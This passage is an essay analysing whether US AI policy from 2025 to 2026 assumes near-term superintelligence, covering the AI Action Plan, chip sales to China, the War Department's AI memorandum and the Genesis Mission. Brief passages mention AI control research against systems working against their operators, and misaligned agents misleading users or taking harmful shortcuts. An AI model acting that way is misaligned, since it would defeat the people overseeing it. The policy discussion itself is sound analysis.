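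The White House's publicity for the launch had the same emphasis (White House, 2025). Rubio called victory "non-negotiable" and hoped the plan would ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology", which is a goal about market share and standards.

The AI Action Plan still treats AI as more than another export industry. It predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time, with new materials and drugs, new forms of education and breakthroughs in mathematics. AI that did all this would be transformative by any reasonable definition. But the plan describes AI as a tool that Americans would use to do these things, and says it would improve workers' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it".

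A search of the full text for the terms that might reveal a belief in something stronger gives the following results.

| Term | Occurrences | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or artificial general intelligence | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Transformative | 4 | Trump's opening quotation; uses of AI by industry; uses of AI by government; new research "paradigms" |
| Frontier | 15 | Mostly the most capable current models and their developers; once, energy technology |
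| Near future | 2 | Both in the passage on the security risks of frontier models |

The plan uses "frontier" 15 times, including once in Trump's opening quotation and twice in the table of contents. As in Biden's memorandum, we can infer little about timing from the word. The four uses of "transformative" are no more helpful. Two concern how Americans apply AI, and the one about research calls for "new and transformative paradigms" that future work might discover. Someone confident that existing methods would soon lead to AGI would have less reason to stress new ones, though they might want both.

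The AI Action Plan does not predict what AI will be able to do by a given year. It calls this an "early stage" for AI and lists goals for "near-term execution", which is a timetable for agencies. It comes closest to acknowledging uncertainty about the pace of change in its section on workers, which proposes a research hub at the Department of Labor to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels" and rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. These proposals are sensible given that uncertainty, and they show that the plan allows for job losses despite what it says about AI complementing workers.

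### Passages that fit a belief in very strong AI

Several parts of the plan would suit a government that expected extremely capable AI. Each part is weaker evidence of that expectation if officials who expected only steady progress would have written the same thing.

The AI Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" in cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It called for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to test for these risks together with the developers.

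Steady progress in AI would be enough to justify this. Anthropic had told the White House in March that its latest model was getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, so some of the risk was already visible. The plan's list of risks is also narrower than the one in Biden's memorandum. It leaves out harmful autonomous behaviour and, more importantly for this question, AI that develops other AI, on which forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend.

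The same passage of the Action Plan calls for studying American models because they are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have in the near future. This reason counts against the superintelligence premise, because a government that expected the leader to pull permanently ahead would not assume that its rivals would soon have the same capabilities. On this point the plan is closer to Dan Wang's prediction that Chinese laboratories will follow closely behind American ones.

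**Interpretability and control.** The Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. It recommends a programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its results), control, and robustness against attempts to make a model misbehave.

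This is the most interesting of these passages because few governments had put such research in a national strategy, and because AI safety researchers use "control" to mean methods that keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. Somebody involved in the drafting probably knew that literature. But the stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, which would be true even of a model no cleverer than those of 2025. The passage is modest evidence that at least one contributor took very strong AI seriously, but very little evidence that the signatories expected it soon.

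**Secure data centres.** The Action Plan calls for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" in order to protect government secrets. The drafters expected the armed forces and intelligence agencies to run AI on their most sensitive data, which needs strong protection whatever the model can do. The plan gives the "vastly expanded capabilities AI systems could have in the future" as one reason for the security, and taken alone, this language sounds like preparation for superintelligence. But if the drafters had been thinking mainly about the theft of a decisive technology, they would have asked for the same protection at the private laboratories that build it.

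**Biosecurity.** The AI Action Plan says AI could "create new pathways" for people who want to make dangerous pathogens. It proposes that institutions with federal research money be required to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that check both the order and the customer. It calls for enforcing this rule instead of relying, as before, on a promise to comply. A new compulsory rule in a document devoted to removing rules is a sign of real concern. But the concern is about a particular misuse, and the checks would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving, because people can order dangerous sequences without help from AI.

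Less prominently, the AI Action Plan recommends that agencies gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and that the Pentagon arrange for priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Both measures would be vital in a race to superintelligence, but they are also routine. Intelligence agencies watch every important foreign military technology, and armed forces commonly arrange to use civilian ships and aircraft in wartime.

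All of these passages would also fit a strategy that assumes steady progress. Together they add a little to the evidence for stronger beliefs, mainly through the vocabulary of the research section. Their number adds little weight because they probably come from the same few advisers and submissions, and so are not independent.

### What the drafters took from Anthropic

Anthropic's March filing is useful to compare with the plan because the company said what it thought the government should do if its forecast was right. After the launch, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan and noted that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own.

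| Subject | Anthropic's request, March 2025 | The plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests for powerful AI | The renamed institute tests frontier models with their developers |
| Foreign AI | Make rivals' AI development a top intelligence priority | Agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects |
| Laboratory security | Classified channels to intelligence agencies, new security standards, encryption of model weights in use | Agencies work with developers to protect their innovations |
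| Chips | Restrict the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and limit orders that escape review | Stricter enforcement, location checks, new controls on parts of chipmaking machines |
| Electricity | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Faster permits and a stronger grid, with no target |
| The economy | Better statistics on AI use, and a study of effects on the tax base | Better statistics, a research hub and retraining |

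The plan covers largely the same subjects as Anthropic's recommendations but leaves out the dates and numbers. The clearest example is electricity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would need about five gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, and based its target on that forecast. Officials who shared the forecast would have had good reason to adopt the target or set their own. The plan instead makes general recommendations that would be useful however fast AI advances.

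The drafters cut back the company's proposals on laboratory security the most. The company had warned that the theft of even one frontier model could undermine the whole export control system, because the thief would get the results of computing power that the controls were meant to deny. It asked for eight measures, but the drafters included only one recommendation, that agencies "collaborate" with developers, and set no standard for the developers to meet. They treated stolen AI much as governments treat other stolen trade secrets, which fits ordinary competition better than an expectation that superintelligence is near.

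The resemblance therefore shows only that officials found Anthropic's advice useful, at least where it was easy to carry out. They could accept the advice without believing the forecast that came with it, just as they could grant OpenAI's requests without expecting AGI.

### How people read the plan

On the day the plan was released, James Pethokoukis (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*. He liked the plan's preference for building over regulating, and read it as a national competitiveness policy that might be adequate for the models of the time. But he worried that it left the country exposed to machines that could one day outthink the people who made them.

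Pethokoukis wanted the administration to consider proposals such as new forms of deterrence between states, tighter control of compute and closer oversight of data centres. He said only that the chance of dangerous AI was "likely not zero", not that superintelligence was near. His criticism is fair, because governments prepare for many disasters they consider unlikely. Not expecting superintelligence soon doesn't by itself excuse the omission, which suggests that officials either gave the possibility very little weight or did not want to discuss it in public.

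Others saw a familiar kind of industrial and security policy. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarized the plan for Lawfare as a bid for supremacy over China that treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. Business leaders quoted by the American Presidency Project praised its help with permits, exports and adoption. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, liked its focus on the benefits of present technology, "which we're all seeing every day". Anthropic's main complaint was that strict export controls and transparency rules for AI development were still needed.

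Wikipedia names Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the plan's main staff drafter. Ball later had doubts about a race with no known finish. If he already had them when he drafted the plan, its title overstates what he believed about the race. He could still have expected very powerful AI, because his doubts count only against the idea that reaching some known threshold, such as AGI, would decide the race.

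Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio all signed the plan, so it is also a compromise. They had different jobs and may have had different expectations of AI. All three would have had to accept any sentence about AGI, but they could endorse dominance without agreeing on what AI would become. The plan's omission of AGI is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of what any one of them expected than the same omission would be in a speech or an essay.

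### The best case for each reading

The case that the plan rests on the premise that superintelligence is near begins with its first page, which quotes Trump as calling it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A lead that nobody can challenge is close to a decisive strategic advantage. The plan also aims to deny advanced compute to adversaries and includes research on AI control, which few people outside AI safety would have thought of. Its drafters also had Anthropic's forecast.

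Officials who believed superintelligence was near would have had good reasons to keep quiet about it. Chinese officials would read the plan, and an open bid for permanent supremacy could have made them race harder or consider sabotage. It might also have seemed to contradict Vance, who had just told American voters that AI would never replace them. The officials did not need to mention AGI to get what they wanted, because data centres, power and chips come first whether or not superintelligence is near.

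This case is possible but weak. Trump's quotation is about technology in general, with AI as an example, and presidents often promise unchallenged leadership. The argument from secrecy is weaker still, because it would explain the missing words equally well in any government document and so cannot show that this one has a hidden premise. Showing that would require recommendations that ordinary competition does not explain, and it explains nearly all of those in the plan.

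The case for ordinary competition has better evidence, because some of the plan's recommendations would be strange if superintelligence were near and decisive. The best example is its support for open-weight models, which anybody can download, including people in China. The plan calls for a "supportive environment" for these models and says they might become global standards in some areas of business and research. It mentions access to model weights only in this passage, where it calls that access essential for academic work. A government that expected a future model's weights to confer lasting power would be unlikely to encourage companies to give weights away.

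Someone who believes in superintelligence could still support open models, because they are usually weaker than the best closed ones and because the world will build on Chinese open models if it can't get American ones. Both reasons are sound, but they justify open models only up to some level of ability, beyond which the government would have to step in. The AI Action Plan sets no such level and leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer.

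The AI Action Plan says that America's bottleneck is "not necessarily the availability of models" but slow adoption, particularly in large, established organizations such as those in health care. It therefore proposes places where companies could try out AI under relaxed rules, access to language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit, and regular comparisons of how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI. This closely matches what RAND calls a "diffusion marathon." If a single breakthrough were about to decide the contest, how quickly hospitals adopt AI would matter much less.

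The plan takes a similar approach to allies. Biden's officials had capped chip sales to most of the world, which lost the United States considerable good will. Trump's officials wanted to export hardware, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", arguing that these countries would otherwise buy from China. A superintelligence project might want allies too, but it would need their chip factories and electricity far more than their business.

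Finally, the government risked little. The plan contains no takeover of laboratories and no crash programme, although the commission had made a crash programme its first recommendation eight months earlier. It calls for "private-sector-led innovation" and asks agencies to work mostly through existing programmes and powers. Where it does ask for a sacrifice, as with export controls on chipmaking parts, the military value of AI is enough to justify it.

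The AI Action Plan is therefore much better read as a plan for ordinary competition over a transformative technology. Its writers do not think of AI as they think of cars or steel, though, because they expect it to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at once. They could have adopted the full superintelligence premise without changing many of their recommendations, and some of them may privately have done so. But they would have had to reconsider their support for open weights and their light treatment of laboratory security.

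## How officials defined winning: markets, chips and military use

David Sacks posted his view of AGI forecasts on X on 9 August 2025, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He was one of the three men who had signed the AI Action Plan, which came out seventeen days earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days before the post, and many users had expected more of it.

### Two officials on AGI

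In a text reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers, people who fear that AI will end in catastrophe, had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he saw a group of models with similar test scores, from companies that kept overtaking one another and were starting to specialize.

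Sacks rejected the part of the superintelligence premise that matters most for a race, the claim that the leader will pull permanently ahead. His evidence, that companies kept overtaking one another, shows only that none had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025. Aschenbrenner expected the acceleration to start around 2027, once AI could do AI research, so a close contest before then is compatible with his forecast. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

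He also did not want a single company to win. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, which he thought helped America win, and he feared that a monopoly would combine corporate and state power. He expected much of the value to go to specialized applications, and thought open models could supply 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. The post does not explain how anyone would know that America had won.

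Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, who worked under Sacks, was blunter and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025) and objected that GPT-5 was a very large improvement on GPT-4 and fitted the existing trend. He argued that the jump looked small because OpenAI had released so many models in between, and that even if GPT-5 had been disappointing, one model from one company would not have meant that major progress was years away.

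Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But governments plan power stations and export rules over several years, and the evidence from GPT-5 could not rule out AGI within that time. Another critical essay, *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, blames a "race to market share" faction in Washington for spreading the idea that AGI was no longer a worry, because the idea suited its policies. That may be so, but the faction may also have sincerely believed the idea.

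The Action Plan does not mention AGI, but its signatories may have expected AGI and kept quiet about it. This is hard to believe of Sacks after August 2025, when he mocked the expectation. If he had wanted to hide that he shared it, he could have said nothing about it, as Kratsios and Rubio did that month.

### Market share as the measure

Krishnan defined winning, which Sacks had not done. In a September 2025 interview, he said that "the metric is market share", as reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant the market share of the whole American "stack", the layers of technology that an AI service needs, from chips to models to applications. In his view, the United States would be winning if most of the world used it. He gave economic dominance and national security as reasons.

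He suggested measuring this share by counting the tokens, or fragments of text, that each country's technology processed. Axios pointed out that this would be very hard, particularly for Chinese systems. Even a perfect count would not establish a permanent winner, since a country's share of the world's tokens could fall from 70% one year to 50% the next.

Krishnan used stronger language at another event that week, saying the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built decisively, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). In theory, a market lead can become insurmountable without superintelligence if customers find it too hard to switch. Mowshowitz doubts that AI works this way. He had changed his main model several times in 2025, usually to one from a different company, and the leading American models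 run on three families of chips. If customers switch that easily, market share is a poor way to gain lasting power.

Krishnan left the White House around the end of June 2026, and by then he no longer sounded as if he thought rapid progress had been a false alarm. In *Inside White House AI Policy*, an episode of the podcast Law, disrupted recorded on 28 July, he said that "we are riding this exponent" and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. He also called the American lead small, because developers of open-weight models had come very close to the frontier.

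Krishnan had come to expect very fast progress, with critical years just ahead, but his idea of winning had changed much less. Asked whether America was really ahead, he offered "a little bit of a scoreboard" based on which models the host and his clients used and which AI companies had the most capital behind them. He did not mention AGI. He was speaking as a private citizen, but he had left the job only a few weeks earlier.

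### Exports and the National Security Strategy

The administration's export programme matched this definition. On the day it published the Action Plan, Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to support groups of American companies that would sell complete AI packages abroad, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in an interview that week that America had the best companies in each layer of the AI stack and should "share it with the world", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*. He expected these exports to help set global standards and counter Chinese influence.

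Krishnan's favourite example was an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, under which partners in the region would build US-aligned data centres and fill them with American chips. He said it was "all about ensuring the dominance of the American AI stack". He was using "dominance", a word from Trump's January 2025 order, to mean that other countries would buy American technology.

Kratsios gave a similar account at an international summit in Delhi in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he criticized Biden's chip rule for putting partners such as India in a second tier. As evidence that America was leading, he cited its booming AI industry, whose biggest companies were each worth more than all the companies in Britain's FTSE 100 share index combined. He was speaking to potential customers, so he had reason to emphasize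 commerce. Still, stock market value is an odd measure of a race to a decisive strategic advantage, since investors also pay for ordinary profits many years away.

The National Security Strategy is the president's formal statement of the country's foreign and defence policy goals. Federal law requires each administration to send one to Congress, but like the Action Plan it has no legal force of its own. Trump's appeared in early December 2025. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the strategy's "core, vital interests" include ensuring that American technology and standards "drive the world forward", particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. ANSI, an institute that coordinates technical standards, highlighted the same sentence in *US National Security Strategy Released* (2025).

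This goal fits ordinary competition well. Standards matter because companies that build to them win sales, and other countries can adopt, amend or replace them. The drafters also grouped AI with two other technologies. No one expects either of those to give its first owner control over all rivals within a few years. Drafters who expected that of AI would have had a strong reason to treat it separately.

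### Chips for China

Officials can say they want market share while privately aiming for something greater. The chips they let China buy are better evidence of their aims, because advanced chips are the input to frontier AI that the United States can most easily withhold.

Officials compare chips by "total processing performance". To calculate it, they multiply the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Officials also look at memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. The scores below are calculated from the makers' published specifications.

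| Chip | Processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Trump administration's policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Halted April 2025; allowed from July 2025, later for 15% of revenue |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026, for a 25% charge |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | The same as for the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Refused |

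Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within Biden's export limits. The Trump administration stopped its export to China in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia's rival AMD received permission to sell a comparable chip, the MI308. News of the reversal came about a week before the White House published the Action Plan, which aimed to deny advanced compute to adversaries. In August the government announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales.

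The larger change came on 8 December 2025, days after the National Security Strategy appeared. Trump announced that he would let American companies sell H200 and MI325X chips to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20. It is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, and is powerful enough to train advanced models.

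The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, its officials had refused such sales by default. They now judge each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X is just under the first limit.

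The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The companies sent the chips to China through the United States so that the government could collect its 25% as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

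These conditions do more to protect American buyers than to limit Chinese ones. The bureau wrote that it wanted to ensure China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This standard would be met even if China had almost as much computing power as the United States, whereas a country seeking a decisive advantage would want a large and growing gap.

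Officials then approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the publication of licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, about a quarter. Tencent was to get 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes support the Chinese military. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale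 of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026).

Far fewer chips reached China than were approved, at least at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export office, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

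Shipments then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The government's 25% would be $600 million, which is very little in a federal budget of trillions.

The approvals are better evidence of what officials believed than the number of chips delivered. Officials control licences, but deliveries also depend on Nvidia, the buyers and the Chinese government.

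Officials continued to restrict the best chips. Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) that some officials feared in June 2026 that Chinese firms had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries abroad, and that new guidance was meant to close this loophole. The government also applied export controls to AI models that month, for reasons related to cyberattacks.

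On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, and the government had issued new export restrictions the previous day. Nvidia's new chair said the board recognized that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The halt may be the start of a stricter policy, but the announcement came from Nvidia rather than the government, and it followed almost a year in which officials had been willing to allow sales.

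### Why the sales are hard to square with a race to dominance

Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold each year, which gives a rough idea of how much chips help a country that is behind. If compute is the main thing holding that country back, doubling its supply moves it forward by about 0.3 years (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or between three and four months.

Few people would notice a gain of three or four months in an ordinary market. But somebody who expects AI to take over AI research within a few years, and the first country to reach that point to keep its lead permanently, would consider those months too much to give up for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at the same September 2025 event as Krishnan that selling chips to China was self-defeating even if the goal was market share, because the chips help Chinese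 companies improve their models.

Supporters of the sales have several answers, and somebody who believes that superintelligence is near could accept some of them more easily than others.

Krishnan replied to Amodei that every chip Nvidia sells in China is one that Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, does not sell. With less revenue, Huawei would develop more slowly, and China would keep depending on American hardware. Kessler also said the H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

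The timing is a problem for anyone who believes superintelligence is near, because Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power as soon as its engineers plug them in, whereas the harm to Huawei builds up over several generations of chips. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the quality of Huawei's chips in 2032 hardly matters. Washington could still use China's dependence as a threat, since it could cut off supplies at a critical moment, but the chips it had already sold would keep working. A believer who wanted that kind of power over China would do better to rent it computing time in American data centres, where operators could cut off its access.

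The argument also depends on China being willing to buy American chips. Axios reported that by September 2025 Beijing had told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. In December Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, as Roy noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). The administration still issued its rule a month later. Chinese companies eventually bought $2.4 billion worth of chips in one quarter, so the rejection was not complete, but they are not reliably dependent on American chips while their government is trying to replace those chips.

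Someone who believes superintelligence is near could most easily accept the defense of chip exports that the chips are too weak or too few to matter. Krishnan said of the H20 that "we're not giving them our best" and that the quantities were small. He compared the exports with Elon Musk's plan to run a million Blackwell chips at one company by early 2026.

This is a good defence of selling the H20 but a much weaker one of selling the H200. Two to three H200s can match the processing performance of one B200, though they need more electricity and space. If all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, and all were H200s or MI325Xs, they would have had a little over two-fifths of the processing performance of Musk's million Blackwells. That is small compared with the whole American industry but enough for several large training projects. Someone who believes superintelligence is near could support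 selling the H20 and perhaps a few H200s, but would need a very confident estimate of China's existing supply before approving hundreds of thousands.

Trade bargaining may explain the decisions better than any theory about AI. Trump eased the H200 controls after a summit with Xi Jinping, and Reuters describes the result as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. Trump's stated reasons were American jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. These reasons would not persuade someone who believed that superintelligence was near and that the winner would gain lasting power, because jobs and tax revenue would do little to make up for losing.

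Someone who believes superintelligence is near might still trade chips to China for something the American AI effort could not do without, such as minerals that only China can supply in quantity. The White House (2026) warned in its science and technology strategy for national security that potential adversaries were trying to control the extraction and refining of critical minerals. If the United States had no other way to get the materials it needs for chip factories and weapons, selling some older chips might do less harm than going without those materials.

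Government departments also disagree, so the policy may not rest on a single belief. The Pentagon considers Alibaba and Tencent linked to China's military, but the Commerce Department approved sales to both. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Mast, who published the licence records, is a Republican, like the president.

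Someone who believes superintelligence is near could accept this as a description of what happened, but not as a reason for the sales. Some officials may well hold that belief and have lost the argument. The resulting policy still wasn't based on it, because a government convinced that the next few years would settle everything would hardly let whichever department pushed hardest decide on the sales.

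The H20 reversal is weak evidence against the premise because the chip had limited computing power. The H200 decision is the strongest evidence against the premise in the record up to early 2026. It involved large numbers of powerful chips, Trump announced it personally, and the only defences that fit it well depend on trade, revenue or a long contest with Huawei.

### The War Department's AI strategy

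Military planners have more reason than trade officials to think about a decisive advantage. On 9 January 2026, less than a week before the H200 rule took effect, Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memorandum on AI to the leaders of the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. It was one of three memorandums that day, and a speech followed on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

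In the memorandum, the Department of War (2026) set itself the goal of "Military AI Dominance", which it would reach by becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader who answers for the results:

- Swarm Forge brings combat units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents that help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles, including the choice and attack of targets.
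- Ender's Foundry builds faster simulations of war against opponents who also use AI.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more active and its results easier to measure.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial models to the department's three million soldiers and civilian staff.
- Enterprise Agents applies AI agents to office work.

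Most of the deadlines were short.

| Deadline | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 (30 days) | Each service, command and agency picks at least three further projects and lists the data it holds |
| 10 March (60 days) | Plans for hiring and training AI staff |
| 9 April (90 days) | Tests of whether models are "objective", for use in choosing suppliers |
| 8 July (180 days) | New AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the model |
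| 9 July (six months) | First demonstrations of the seven projects |
| Continuing | New commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release |

The last of these orders is the best evidence of what the department expected. Hegseth complained that it could not work with models that were "months or years old", which is reasonable when models improve so quickly. But companies and governments in much of the world can also use a publicly released model. Hegseth wanted to be an early customer, whereas a planner who thought that one future model would decide the balance of power would want it before anyone else and would want the developer to keep it off the market.

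He expected the American advantage to come from how well the armed forces used these models. He described "adoption rates" and how long each cycle of improvement took as "decisive variables", and said one of the country's strengths was combat data that no other military has. He wrote that to become AI-first, the department should imagine how its procedures would look "if current AI technology existed when they were created" and rebuild them accordingly. Current technology was enough for the transformation he had in mind. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, held a similar view. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael complained the department had long used too little AI.

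Hegseth's time scale supports the same conclusion. He predicted that AI would redefine military affairs "over the next decade" and called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future". If the companies' forecasts were right, a race to AGI would end much sooner.

The memorandum mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, although Congress had ordered the same department only weeks earlier to set up a committee on AGI. The memorandum has a classified annex on special initiatives, which could include work on more advanced AI. But nothing in the public part suggests this, and classified annexes are routine in military planning.

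Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This sentence alarmed people who worry about AI safety more than the rest of the memorandum did. In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement among the department's offices, since the passage is about slow procedures. The research meaning is at least as likely, since the document is about deploying AI models.

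If he did mean it in that sense, how reckless the sentence is depends on the kind of AI he had in mind. With the models of early 2026, imperfect alignment could mean a planning tool that misleads its users or an agent that takes a harmful shortcut. Such failures can kill people in war, but commanders can withdraw the tool. With superintelligence, imperfect alignment could mean permanent loss of control, in which case the country that built it first would gain nothing. Believers in a race sometimes accept that danger because they fear a rival's victory more, so the sentence could reflect that view. But his orders all concern the use of commercial models, so it reads more naturally as impatience with testing.

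Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the obstacles. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The Action Plan called for the Pentagon's research agency to study how to control AI systems and understand their reasoning, but the January memorandum doesn't mention that research.

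*New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the White House had ranked military technologies in four tiers. AI was a leading priority along with undersea and space technology, while quantum computing and biotechnology ranked lower. This is what one would expect from planners who see AI as one very important military technology among several. But a believer in superintelligence might also keep submarines near the top, since a country would rely on their missiles to deter a rival that got superintelligence first.

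## The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan Project comparison

A year after the commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, Trump compared a scientific research programme to the Manhattan Project. His order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, which he said called for a historic national effort. The order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and nearly all of it is about what scientists could do with AI.

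### How the mission works

Trump gave the job to the Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons and oversees 17 national laboratories. The department must build an "American Science and Security Platform" with five main parts:

- federal scientific datasets, which Trump called the largest such collection in the world
- the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing
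- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks
- AI agents that test hypotheses, compare designs and automate routine steps
- robotic laboratories and production tools that can run experiments under AI direction

The search for a new material shows how the parts could work together. A model trained on decades of measurements predicts which compounds might have the right properties. An agent picks the most promising and simulates them on a supercomputer. A robotic laboratory makes and measures the best few, and the results go back into the dataset to improve the next round of predictions. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, described it as "one closed-loop system" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and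 Innovation* (2025).

The order lists six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. It also sets deadlines, shown here as calendar dates.

| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Propose at least 20 national challenges |
| 22 February (90 days) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
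| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August (270 days) | "Seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November (one year) | Report to the president, and again every year |

The August deadline was the most important and also the loosest, because the secretary only had to try, and only if there was money.

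The government relies on companies for much of the mission's AI. By mid-2026 at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, had signed agreements with the Department of Energy, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a review by the think tank IFP. In July the department announced that partners had committed more than $800 million, including computing time, access to models, expertise and some cash (Department of Energy, 2026). By then 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic bodies belonged to the mission's consortium.

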